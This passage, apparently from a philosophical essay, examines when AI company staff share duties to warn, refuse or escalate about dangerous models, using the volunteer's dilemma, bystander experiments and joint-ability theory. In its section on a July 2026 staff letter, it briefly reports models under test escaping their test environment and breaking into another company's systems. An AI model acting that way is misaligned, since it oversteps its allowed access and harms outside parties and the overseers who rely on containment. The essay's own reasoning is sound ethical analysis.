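Another argument is that false alarms become more likely as more people are allowed to give a warning on their own. Suppose twelve reviewers read a harmless user's messages, each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking him dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. If any of them may call the police on her own judgement, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Real reviewers read the same words and often have the same training, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the true figure would be lower. Leaving the decision to the company prevents the most alarmed reviewer from deciding for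 everyone, but it can also silence the only reviewer who is right.

An overruled reviewer at OpenAI could have accepted the decision and still asked a colleague to watch for a second account, or argued that the threshold shouldn't require imminent danger. Someone who believes the duty is the company's can welcome both actions, since they help the company do its duty better.

### The case that the duty returns to the staff

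A father who asks a babysitter to watch his daughter at the pool, and then sees from the window that the babysitter is asleep, has to go down himself. He gave the babysitter the job to keep his daughter safe, and that is no longer working. Similarly, staff may leave a warning to their company because it is usually better placed to give one. If the company fails to warn the people in danger, staff no longer have that reason to leave it to the company, and those people still need a warning.

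A defender of the company view can reply that the father had a duty to his daughter before he hired anybody, whereas the reviewer only ever had a duty to report, so no duty to warn can return to her. But this reply gives her job too much weight. If she saw smoke coming from the flats next door and her manager told her not to call the fire brigade, almost everyone would think she should call anyway. She would have that duty because she could see people in danger and had a phone, and taking a job as a reviewer doesn't remove it.

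The fire is an easy case because the danger is obvious. The messages of June 2025 were harder to interpret, so the company's contrary judgement deserved some weight, though how much depends on how the company reached it. Without assuming that she was right about the user, a dissenter can check whether the people who decided had read the messages, whether they gave a reason, and whether that reason had anything to do with the danger. If an experienced investigator read everything and explained why the threat seemed remote, deference is reasonable. But if an executive who had read nothing refused to warn anyone because the story might embarrass the company, the refusal is no evidence that the user was harmless.

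Companies also have an interest in the answer. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are the ones who make money from them. This supports outside checks more than it supports every employee acting alone, but without them, dissenting staff may be the only check on the company.

De George's rule for going public fits this side of the argument better than it fits the company view. He counts a refusal by the board among the conditions that permit a worker to go outside the company, so being overruled gives her more freedom to speak. Telling the police privately about one user is also a smaller step than telling a newspaper. But De George thinks going public becomes a duty only if the evidence would convince an impartial observer. If about a dozen people read the messages and only some of them wanted to call the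 police, the evidence probably didn't meet that condition.

### One dissenter or several

One employee could have told the RCMP about Van Rootselaar with a phone call. This was therefore not a joint-necessity case, and any duty to call could have belonged to each dissenter separately. The risk was that each would leave it to another. Before the decision, an employee could reasonably assume that the company was dealing with it. Once the company overruled them, the dissenters knew it would not call, and they lost one of their best excuses for doing nothing. If they had all heard the decision together, each also knew that the others knew this too.

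Together they could also have got the decision reopened more easily than any of them could alone. A manager can easily dismiss one worried reviewer, but it is much harder to dismiss five who return with a written objection and ask for written reasons. The dissenters had already discussed the case with one another, so on Schwenkenbecher's account they may well have had a joint duty to press for a second look. On Collins's account, each would instead have had a duty to respond to the others. On either account, they would have gone back to management before anyone called the police, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

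Agreement among dissenters is also some evidence that they are right, and the more of them there are, the stronger that evidence is. The Decoder says only that "some" of the dozen wanted to contact the police, and Infobae reports that the plaintiffs mention two. Two out of twelve have more reason to doubt themselves than eight would, but they may still be right, particularly if they had read the messages most closely.

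On the public evidence, the dissenters at OpenAI probably had a duty to ask the company for its reasons and for a second look. Whether any of them had a duty to call the police against the company's decision is much less clear, though one who did so could have justified it. The employees in the invented case would have less reason to defer to the company, because anybody can test whether a filter fails in long conversations, whereas one can only predict whether a teenager will act on her fantasies. If the executive watched the filter fail and approved the release anyway, the employees would not need to wonder whether they had misread the evidence.

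## How many people a warning, a refusal or an escalation needs

A single dissenter at OpenAI could have warned the police alone, but if she had stopped work in protest instead, the company might hardly have noticed. This difference matters to the dispute about joint duties because much of the case for such duties starts from situations in which nobody can succeed alone.

A warning may need only one credible person. A refusal usually needs many, since a company can manage without a few people. An escalation needs each person in a chain to pass the matter on, so one manager can stop it.

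### When one voice is enough

Suppose each of the twelve has full proof of the fault, and the regulator will act on a single report. Each can then have a duty to warn, but each can also leave the warning to the others.

The standard model of this problem comes from the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, describes a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone, but everyone would prefer the volunteer to be somebody else. Applied to a warning, the simplest version assumes the following:

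- N people know of the danger, and each decides whether to speak without knowing what the others will do.
- One warning always works, and further warnings add nothing.
- Everyone gains b if anybody warns. Each person who speaks pays a cost c, which is less than b, even if others speak too.
- The people are all alike, and each stays silent with the same probability, q.

The benefit need not be money. Someone who cares about the water supply gains something when the water is safe.

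A person who speaks gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. People will leave the choice to chance only if speaking and silence are equally good for them, so

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

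The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when the loss from speaking, c, is a tenth of the benefit, b, and when it is half. A person who is alone always speaks, because the benefit is greater than the loss.

| People who know | Each speaks, c/b = 0.1 | All silent, c/b = 0.1 | Each speaks, c/b = 0.5 | All silent, c/b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
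| 2 | 90% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 37% | 6% | 13% | 44% |
| 12 | 19% | 8% | 6% | 47% |

With the lower cost, a pair has a 1 per cent chance of staying silent and a group of twelve has about an 8 per cent chance. In equilibrium, the chance that everybody else stays silent is c/b, here 10 per cent, whatever the group's size. As the group grows, each person becomes more likely to stay silent, by just enough to keep that chance at 10 per cent. The chance that everyone stays silent therefore rises towards 10 per cent but never reaches it.

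The game also has equilibria in which one particular person speaks and the rest stay silent. These are much better for the people who drink the water, but the twelve would need a way to decide who speaks. They could have a rule that the senior tester reports all serious faults, or one employee could write "I'll send it tonight" in the chat.

The twelve also differ in how much they stand to lose by speaking, and the researchers stand to lose least. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* argues that such differences can help. If one person clearly has less to lose than the rest, everyone knows whom to expect the warning from. But the researchers also have the weakest evidence. Speaking together may also reduce the risk to each person, since a company can't easily dismiss its whole testing team. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*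 (2025) models this by letting the loss from volunteering fall exponentially as more people volunteer. If that loss is small enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce the warning.

### What bystanders do

The murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 prompted psychologists to study why bystanders may not help in an emergency. According to Steven Pinker in Behavioral Scientist, only six people witnessed parts of the attack, two people called the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until the ambulance came. The New York Times had wrongly reported that 38 people watched and did nothing. The experiments that followed are better evidence than the case itself.

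Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what the other listeners were doing, but she could leave her room and tell an assistant down the hall.

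Of the students who thought that nobody else was listening, 85 per cent reported the seizure before the victim's microphone went dead. The figure was 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were. The differences are large, but the first and last groups had only thirteen students each.

The victim was much more likely to get help than the last figure suggests. Darley and Latané calculate the chance that at least one of n bystanders helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each bystander's chance of helping. If each of five bystanders has a 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 84 per cent, almost the same as the 85 per cent for a lone bystander. But the larger group was slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had helped, while nobody who thought that four others were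 listening had acted.

Later studies have mostly found the same reluctance, though its strength varies a good deal. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, people helped modestly less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). This difference can nearly disappear when the danger is obvious. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those with company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

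Evidence from real street fights is more hopeful. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, studied 219 clips from street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and the odds of help rose by about 10 per cent with each additional bystander. On average 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. The study counted even a calming gesture as help, and it could not test whether the same people would have done more alone. A street fight is also easy to notice, and everyone present can see who has stepped in.

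These results fit one of the two predictions of the volunteer's dilemma. As *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) points out, the model predicts that in a larger group each person is less likely to act, and that the chance of anyone acting is also lower. Experiments support the first prediction but usually not the second.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, suggests why. In his experiment, a victim lost a point every second until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss. Lone bystanders chose to help at once 61 per cent of the time, but bystanders in groups of four did so only 11 per cent of the time. Most of the rest chose to wait, apparently hoping that somebody else would help. Yet victims got help 98 per cent of the time with four bystanders, compared with 75 per cent with one. About 30 per cent of the bystanders never helped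 at all. A lone bystander might be one of these people, but a group of four would almost always include somebody willing to help.

The 8 per cent figure for twelve people assumes that everyone would speak if they were alone. Many employees who could lose their jobs might not, so the figure is not a forecast. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), Campos-Mercade applies this point to whistleblowing. Several witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report if few workers would risk retaliation, but less likely if nearly all would, because people in a group wait for each other. He checked the idea against 80 earlier studies. Help was more likely from a group in 48 of them and from a lone bystander in 32. The lone bystander tended to be more likely to provide help once about 80 per cent of people would help when alone.

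Conscientious testers may be more likely to stay silent about a fault than they think, because each knows the others are the sort of people who would report one.

### Knowing what the others know

Hoping that somebody else will speak makes sense only if somebody else knows. Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues tested this in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016). According to *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016), more than 2,000 people recruited online played merchants who earned a dollar a day, in groups of two or five. Sometimes the market's manager needed one merchant's help. Helping cost half a dollar, and if nobody helped, everyone lost the whole dollar. In the model's terms, c/b was a half.

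What the merchants knew about each other changed what they did:

- Merchants who had the news from a private messenger, and thought that the others were ignorant of it, tended to help.
- They tended not to help if they knew that the others had heard but the others didn't know that they had. The others would each feel that it was up to them.
- If they also knew that the others knew that they had heard, but the others didn't realise this, they tended to help again, since the others might now be leaving it to them.
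- If a loudspeaker had told everyone, helping fell somewhere in between, and merchants in groups of five helped less than merchants in pairs.

According to Pinker, the size of the group made little or no difference except when the need was common knowledge. So if the twelve all learn of the fault on one call, each may become less likely to warn the regulator than if each had learned of it privately, provided that one report is enough. Unlike the merchants, though, people on a call can discuss who will help. Avoiding the call would be a mistake, but ending it without choosing someone to write to the regulator would be a worse one.

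De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that people treat an event that everyone witnesses as common knowledge, but sometimes assume common knowledge where there is none. For example, a tester could easily assume that everybody has read her post when two colleagues have muted the chat.

### Ten days instead of six minutes

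Having days or weeks to decide, rather than a few minutes, may not by itself help professionals much. Darley and Latané's students had six minutes to report a seizure, but nobody who had failed to report it within three ever did. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping and were still undecided, and an employee could remain undecided in the same way for ten days.

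However, the students could not use the extra minutes to consult each other or learn more. An employee who is unsure can rerun the test the next day and ask a colleague about it the day after. Darley and Latané suggest that communication might have counteracted the effect. None of the experiments above involved people who could confer for days.

Other differences make the professionals' position harder. A student who left her room found an assistant who took over at once, while a tester may write to a regulator who never replies. A filter that fails after several hours of conversation isn't frightening in the way the seizure was. The student also risked some embarrassment in front of strangers, while a professional may risk it in front of colleagues.

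Fear of colleagues' disapproval could keep people quiet even if nobody is hoping for another volunteer. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) models the chance that witnesses disapprove of someone who steps in. If r is the chance that any one witness will disapprove, the chance that at least one of N will is 1 − (1 − r)^N. With r at 12 per cent, there is a 47 per cent chance of disapproval from at least one of the five colleagues who would read an employee's message in the chat. Those colleagues would not see a confidential email to a regulator. A private channel may therefore do more good than a rule about who should speak if people are held back by fear of disapproval, but the rule may do more if they are waiting for each other.

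Staff also probably couldn't tell which of these was affecting them. Darley and Latané's students knew that others were listening but thought this made no difference to what they did. The lesson that carries over best from the experiments is that an employee should distrust her certainty that she would speak up, or that somebody else already has, and check.

### Refusal needs numbers

The problem is very different if the act needs several people. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) studies a version of the game in which at least *k* people must act, and those who act lose *c* even if too few join them. If fewer than *k* act, everyone loses *a*, which is more than *c*. This describes a refusal quite well, because an employee who stops work may lose her job whether or not the release goes ahead.

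One more refusal changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 other people refuse. Refusing is therefore worth its cost only if

Pr(exactly k − 1 others refuse) × a > c.

If one person is enough (k = 1), as with a simple warning, each person has more reason to speak when the others are likely to stay silent. If four people are needed (k = 4), the others' reluctance gives each person less reason to act. An employee who expects all her colleagues to keep working can expect to achieve nothing by stopping.

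Suppose that the release will be stopped only if at least four of the six employees refuse to prepare it, and that refusing would harm each of them a tenth as much as the release would. An employee's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other five refuse, so refusing is worthwhile for her only if the chance of that is above 10 per cent. The chance is 31 per cent if she thinks each of the others is 50 per cent likely to refuse, but only 5 per cent if she thinks each is 20 per cent likely to. All six could make the lower estimate and keep working, even though they all want the release stopped and could stop it together.

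The argument from joint necessity is strongest here, because no employee can stop the release by refusing alone, but four can by refusing together. Someone who accepts only individual duties can still ask each employee to say, "I'll stop if three others will," which is far less risky than stopping first. But a duty to make that offer, like the duty to recruit, depends on what the employees could do together.

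How many people a refusal needs depends on the company's rules. One of three testers can block a release that all of them must approve, but all three must decline if any one of them may approve it. Few experiments have tested acts that need everyone, and their results differ. Campos-Mercade reports that in a study by Falk and colleagues, a mouse survived only if every member of a group made a costly choice to save it, and people were more likely to let the mouse die when they were in a group. In a similar experiment by Bartling and Özdemir, about paying for leprosy surgery in India, people in groups were no less likely to give. Bartling and Özdemir suggest that "if I don't, someone else will" may no longer persuade people where social norms are very strong. Testers might have such a norm against approving something they know to be unsafe.

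People may also refuse for reasons that don't depend on how many others join them. On Davis's theory, an employee who stops work to avoid complicity has succeeded even if the company replaces her immediately. But if the aim is to protect the public, a refusal by too few people can do harm. If the four contractors stop testing and the company's rules don't require an outside report, the company may release a model that fewer people have examined.

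### Warnings that need more than one person

A warning resembles a refusal in needing several people if the recipient would ignore one person, or if no one person has enough of the evidence. The argument from joint necessity therefore also applies to the case in which a tester, a contractor and a researcher each hold one of three proofs, because none of them has enough evidence alone.

Such cases are probably less common than they look, because recipients differ in how much they need before they can act. The regulator in that example waits for complete proof, but a regulator with the power to demand the company's test results, or to test the filter itself, might need only one email telling it where to look. A newspaper may want a second source before it prints anything, while a water utility could take precautions after a single call. A contractor should ask whether a different recipient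 would act on what she has before concluding that she can do nothing alone.

A partial warning also keeps some of its value while others decide whether to add to it. If the contractor sends her logs on Monday and the researcher writes a week later, the regulator can still combine what they sent. An employee who stops work, by contrast, may be replaced before the next one stops. People contributing to a warning therefore have less need to be sure beforehand that others will act, and less excuse for waiting until they are sure.

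### A chain has no spare links

An escalation also needs several people, but they act one after another. Suppose a report has to go from a team leader to a manager, then to a director, and then to the executive who approves releases. If each has a 90 per cent chance of doing the right thing with it, the chance that the release stops is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A second, independent route to the same executive raises this to about 83 per cent. Extra routes can't raise it above 90 per cent, because the executive must still act on the report.

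A joint duty adds little here, even though this is strictly a joint-necessity case because the outcome needs all four people. The director doesn't have to guess whether the manager will act, because he knows whether he has received the report. Once he has it, he can do his part alone, and nobody else on that route can do it for him. An individual duty to pass on serious reports, like the one that comes with a manager's job, covers the case well.

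Any of the six employees at the bottom of the chain can start the report, so starting it is another volunteer's dilemma. If it stalls, they may not know where. If the manager doubted the evidence, more signatures might persuade him. But if he was on holiday and never opened the report, a sixth signature won't help, and the employees would do better to ask the director whether it arrived.

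## How much the members must be able to communicate

An employee can send one email to find out whether a report reached the director. A contractor has more trouble finding out whether any employee would come forward with her, because she may not know that an employee has seen the fault. If people can jointly owe only what they are jointly able to do, what the twelve owe depends partly on how much contact they need to count as able.

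### What joint ability requires

In her book, Schwenkenbecher distinguishes a strong, an intermediate and a weak view of joint ability:

- On the strong view, people are jointly able to do something only if they can do it as a joint action, with the matching intentions and shared beliefs that this involves.
- On the intermediate view, it is enough that they can take part in a joint intentional activity. Each must contribute on purpose, but they need not meet every condition of joint action.
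- On the weak view, they need only have individual abilities that would combine to produce the result.

*Joint Abilities* (Albertzart 2025) defends a strong view, which requires members to form certain intentions and beliefs about one another. The six employees could form these after a short exchange in the chat, but the twelve could not on the first day, because a researcher can't form them about people she has never heard of.

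On Collins's undemanding view, a group is able to produce a result if each member can do their part in a pattern of behavior that would reliably produce it, even if the members don't know about the pattern. So if the twelve hold all the proof between them, they are able from the start to get the release halted. But Collins doesn't think this ability gives them a duty.

Schwenkenbecher's own definition requires more than this. As Albertzart quotes it, two people are jointly able to do something if:

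- each can do a part of it;
- the two parts together produce the result;
- the parts are compatible, so that both people can do theirs; and
- the two are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them".

A tester's recording and a contractor's logs easily meet the first two conditions. They would fail the third if the company would cut off everyone's access as soon as either woman sent anything. The fourth is harder to apply, because "in principle" could cover almost anyone with a telephone. Schwenkenbecher narrows it by adding that people must be in a position to make their contributions *as* contributions. A contractor who doesn't know that anyone else has evidence can send her logs, but not as her part of a joint warning.

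Collins objects that people can produce some results only if they don't combine their efforts on purpose. Suppose a regulator would believe three reports only if the senders had been unaware of one another. The three could then get the release halted, but not by setting out to do it together. Collins allows, however, that a duty may require an ability that people can use willingly. That seems right, since a duty is supposed to be something people can set out to fulfil.

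Albertzart makes the opposite objection, that Collins and Schwenkenbecher count too much as ability. A large enough crowd of hopeless darts players will almost certainly hit the bull's eye once, but only by luck. Similarly, if thousands of people who tried the preview each complained about something, one of them would probably describe the faulty filter, but it would be odd to say that the crowd had been able to warn the company about it. This objection is a problem for claims about very large groups, but it matters less for the twelve, because each of them knows what her evidence shows.

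On Albertzart's own account, joint ability is a relation between people. If a tester and a contractor stand in this relation, each has an individual ability to warn the regulator with the other. That ability depends on the other person being both able and willing. If a tester's colleagues all refuse to help, she can't give a joint warning with them, though she still has a general ability to give one, just as a cyclist without a bicycle still knows how to ride.

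This describes the tester's situation well, but it is risky as a test of what the group owes. If all twelve are unwilling, each could say she was unable to join in a warning because the other eleven wouldn't. Collins designed her account to rule out that excuse, so it doesn't count people as unable to do something just because they don't want to.

Both Collins and Schwenkenbecher think joint ability comes in degrees. For Collins, a group is more able to produce a result if its members would produce it more reliably across different circumstances. The people of East Germany may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969. Schwenkenbecher adds that people who are very unlikely to succeed may have some joint ability, but too little for a duty. On day one, the twelve might succeed only if three strangers happened to write to the same official in the same week. By day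 four, after a few phone calls, they might succeed even if two of them lost their nerve. Neither philosopher gives a figure at which a duty begins, and Collins expects the cut-off for ability to vary with what is at stake.

### Why a joint duty needs a date

The philosopher Felix Pinkert tries to state exactly when a loose collection of people has the ability that a duty requires. According to Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Pinkert holds that people are immediately able to do something together if exactly one pattern of action stands out as the way to do it, and each believes that her own part in it is needed. They can also be able to do something in stages. For this, they must be immediately able to take some earlier step together, that step must make them able to take the next, and they must believe that it will.

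Suppose the board meets on Thursday. On Monday the six employees can't yet present a full account of the fault, because nobody has worked out who should explain what. But they can all see that they need to meet on Tuesday, and that after the meeting each will know her part. So on Monday they already have the ability to present it on Thursday. If nobody turns up on Tuesday, they may have lost that ability by Wednesday.

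Pinkert concludes that a claim about a joint duty, such as "The employees ought to tell the board", is incomplete until we say when they have the duty and when they have to carry it out. On Monday they may have a duty to tell the board on Thursday, but by Wednesday they may have lost it because they can no longer do so. Without the dates, they could cite their inability on Wednesday to claim that they never had the duty. Pinkert also thinks that whether a given group has a joint duty at a given time is largely a matter of fact. For the twelve, it could depend on whether the contractors' manager passes on messages.

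Collins finds it strange that a group should lack an ability because it has more than one good way of using it. Her examples are large groups whose members don't need to coordinate, such as shoppers whose purchases together standardise the price of milk. Pinkert's condition makes more sense for people who have to match what others do and can't talk to them. For example, a tester and a contractor could each send half the proof to either of two regulators, neither of whom would act on half. Having two good options is then a real obstacle. Once the two can talk, they can pick a regulator, which on Pinkert's account is the earlier step.

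Wringe objects to the requirement about beliefs, arguing that when a group pleads inability as an excuse, the relevant sense of "can" should not depend on its members having them. Otherwise people who had never thought about what they could do together would be unable to do it, and so would have no duty. It seems better to say that the twelve were able to warn the regulator but didn't know it. Their ignorance may still be a good excuse, but then we can ask whether they should have tried harder to find out.

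### Acting together without a word

In 2014, Schwenkenbecher held that people who could not communicate had no joint duty. By 2020, she thought they could have one if the morally best pattern of action was salient, meaning that it stood out to all of them as the thing to do. For example, if Jane falls off her horse, the two people riding with her could help her without speaking, because each could work out her own part from what the two of them needed to do.

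The passengers in one of Wringe's cases have even less contact. Their boat is taking on water close to land, and some of them can't swim. The crew can bring the boat in if those who can swim jump out, but no single swimmer can save it by jumping, and there is no time to organise. If the swimmers stay on board and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say they were unable to help, because each could see what to do without anyone telling her.

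The best pattern is easy to see on the boat because every swimmer's part is the same, but it is much harder to see when people's parts differ. A contractor may not know that the regulator needs evidence about how the public uses the preview, let alone that a researcher has it. Institutions can make a pattern obvious. If everyone in the industry knew of one office that collected reports about dangerous models and put them together, the contractor would only have to send in what she had. Employees, contractors and researchers could then share a duty without meeting, provided each had reason to think that others had noticed the fault too.

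In her later account, Schwenkenbecher says that people will usually have reason to think and act as a group when acting together is already normal in their situation, or when the others have given some sign that they are willing. If six people silently read the same post, none of them has given such a sign, but a tester who replies "I've seen this too, and it worries me" has.

Contact is of limited use if people don't trust one another. Lawford-Smith argues that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason to distrust each other. Wringe replies that they may still have been able to stop him, in the sense that they would have done so if each had tried in the right way. If they had no duty to, he thinks fear, the danger of betrayal or ignorance of an effective method could explain why. For a contractor who suspects that her contact at the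 company would report her, it makes little practical difference whether distrust makes her unable to act or excuses her from acting. Either way, it would help to have someone she could safely ask.

### Messages that may not arrive

According to Albertzart, philosophers widely agree that joint action requires common knowledge of one another's intentions. That would be very demanding for people who can only send messages. Halpern and Moses show why with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camped on either side of an enemy will win if they attack together, but either one will lose his army if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless some message gets through.

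One general sends another the message "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether it arrived, so he waits for a reply. The second general replies, but can't tell whether his reply arrived. If the first general sends a confirmation, he doesn't know whether that arrived either.

No number of messages can solve this. Suppose that some plan sometimes leads the generals to attack and guarantees that neither ever attacks alone, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. Whoever sent the last of these can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks whether it did or not. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. So one fewer message would have been enough. But we began with the smallest number, so there can be no such plan. The generals never attack, even if every messenger gets through, because they know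 that one might not have.

Common knowledge is probably too strict a condition for joint action. If it were required, a tester and a contractor who could only email each other could never act jointly, but people arrange things by email every day. A defender of the strong view could require confident belief instead of knowledge.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that even this replacement needs care. His players don't insist on certainty and will act if the odds are good enough. Adapted to the twelve, the game works as follows:

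- If the fault is serious and the tester and the contractor both write to the regulator, each gains g.
- Anyone who writes alone, or about a trivial fault, loses l, which is greater than g. Staying silent brings neither gain nor loss.
- Only the tester can find out whether the fault is serious. The contractor starts by thinking that it probably isn't.
- If it is serious, the tester's computer automatically tells the contractor's, which automatically confirms, and so on. Each message has a small chance, ε, of going missing, and then the exchange stops.

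A contractor who receives nothing stays silent, because the fault is probably trivial. Now suppose the tester knows that it is serious but has received no confirmation. Either her message went missing, which had a chance of ε, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which had a chance of (1 − ε)ε. The chance that her own message went missing is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

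which is slightly more than a half. If one message in a hundred goes missing, it is 50.25 per cent. So the contractor has more likely than not heard nothing and will stay silent. Since the tester has more to lose than to gain, she stays silent too.

If the contractor has received one message but no answer to her confirmation, she can work out that the confirmation probably went missing and the tester will stay silent, so she stays silent too. The same reasoning applies after each later message. Even if the two computers exchanged forty messages, so that both women knew the fault was serious and knew that the other knew it, neither would write.

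### Why near-certainty may be enough

Few people would behave like this after forty messages, and Rubinstein himself regarded the result as a paradox. The trouble isn't that the two women lack certainty. Let q be the chance that the other person will write. Writing is worthwhile if

qg > (1 − q)l, which means that q > l/(g + l).

If writing alone is three times as bad as success is good, each member needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will write. Reliable email could easily make them that sure. But the computers keep confirming each message until one goes missing, so one of the two never gets a reply to her last message. That leaves her less than 50 per cent sure that the other will write.

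The remedy is to send fewer messages. Suppose the two agree beforehand that the tester will send a single email if the fault is serious, and that nobody will confirm it. The tester can then be 99 per cent sure it arrived, and a contractor who reads it knows the tester sent it. Both have good reason to write to the regulator. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) generalises this idea by replacing "everyone knows" at each level of common knowledge with "everyone believes with probability at least p". If p is high enough, people can often act much as they would with common knowledge.

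So the twelve need to agree on which message is the last, but their channels don't have to be perfect. A tester might write, "I'm sending my recording at noon on Friday. If you say yes, I'll count on your logs, and I won't write again." A group call works even better because everyone can see who is listening.

The generals also have more reason to hesitate than people giving a warning, because a partial warning can still be useful later. A contractor who would lose less by acting alone doesn't need to be as sure that the tester will act too.

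### Waiting for enough others

With twelve people, much depends on how many others must come forward before each person will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter calls this number a person's threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example is a riot, but the model works just as well for a warning.

Suppose the twelve have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks whatever the others do. The person with a threshold of 1 has now seen one person speak, so she speaks too. Two people have now spoken, so the person with a threshold of 2 speaks, and so on until all twelve have spoken.

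If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but nobody would follow her. The number of speakers would fall from twelve to one, although the average threshold would rise only from 5.5 to about 5.6. Granovetter concludes that we can't infer people's attitudes from what a group does. An outsider who saw one employee speak while eleven kept quiet might think the eleven didn't care, when nearly all of them would have spoken in slightly different circumstances.

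A little communication between the two people who now have a threshold of 2 would solve the problem. If they discover that they share this threshold and agree to speak at the same time, each will be joined by two others, the person who has already spoken and the other member of the pair. That makes three speakers, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and everyone else follows. The other nine don't have to coordinate with anyone, as long as they can see who has spoken.

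But they may not be able to see it. In the earlier example, where thresholds run from 0 to 11, the employees might have those from 0 to 5, the contractors those from 6 to 9, and the researchers 10 and 11. If the employees speak only in their chat, all six will come forward there, but no contractor will know. If the six sign a public statement instead, the first contractor will see six names and add hers, and eventually the researchers will join too. So the six could bring out the whole group without contacting any of the others directly.

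A person's threshold describes what she will do, not what she ought to do. But if she has a duty to be ready to join in, as Aas argues, it seems reasonable that she should also tell the others how many of them she is waiting for. If nobody shares this number, only one person may speak even when all twelve are ready to.

### The July letter

AI staff tried something like a public statement in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The next week, staff from competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and by September there were more than 1,300, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signatories asked the American government to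 support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said they were asking because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A public list of names does this well. An engineer at Google may already have guessed that people at OpenAI shared her worries. After reading the list, she knew that many of them did and that they could all read it too.

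The letter shows that many people in competing companies can act together with no common organisation and little contact. This was easy partly because everyone had the same thing to do, as on Wringe's boat. The letter also counts against Pinkert's conditions, if read strictly. More than a thousand people signed, so hardly any of them can have believed that their own signature was needed, yet they plainly made the statement together.

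But signing a general letter doesn't warn anyone of a specific fault. The signatories described a risk from the whole direction of AI research and asked for tools that don't yet exist. They did not identify a model, say what was wrong with it or tell anyone to take precautions. If one of the testers among the twelve had signed, the regulator would have learned nothing about the filter and a water utility would have had no reason to change anything, so she would still have had whatever duty to warn she had before signing.

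Signing was also much safer than most warnings would be. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also records Anthropic's endorsement. An Anthropic employee could sign alongside her own chief executive, so we can learn little from her signature about how many others she would want to join her before she defied him.

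The letter may still make later warnings easier, because a tester who wants to approach someone at another company now has a list of people who share her general concern. The list is less useful for finding contractors and outside researchers, since it names company employees.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his thread, in which he wrote that senior people tone down what they tell the press but express fear in private. He was optimistic about coordination between the companies and appealed directly to researchers who still worked there.

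Many of Coxon's colleagues had already shared similar opinions with each other. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quote an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", which seems to have been a figure of speech. Coxon made public the kind of opinion people had been expressing in the chat, but it was the New York Times that later quoted messages from it.

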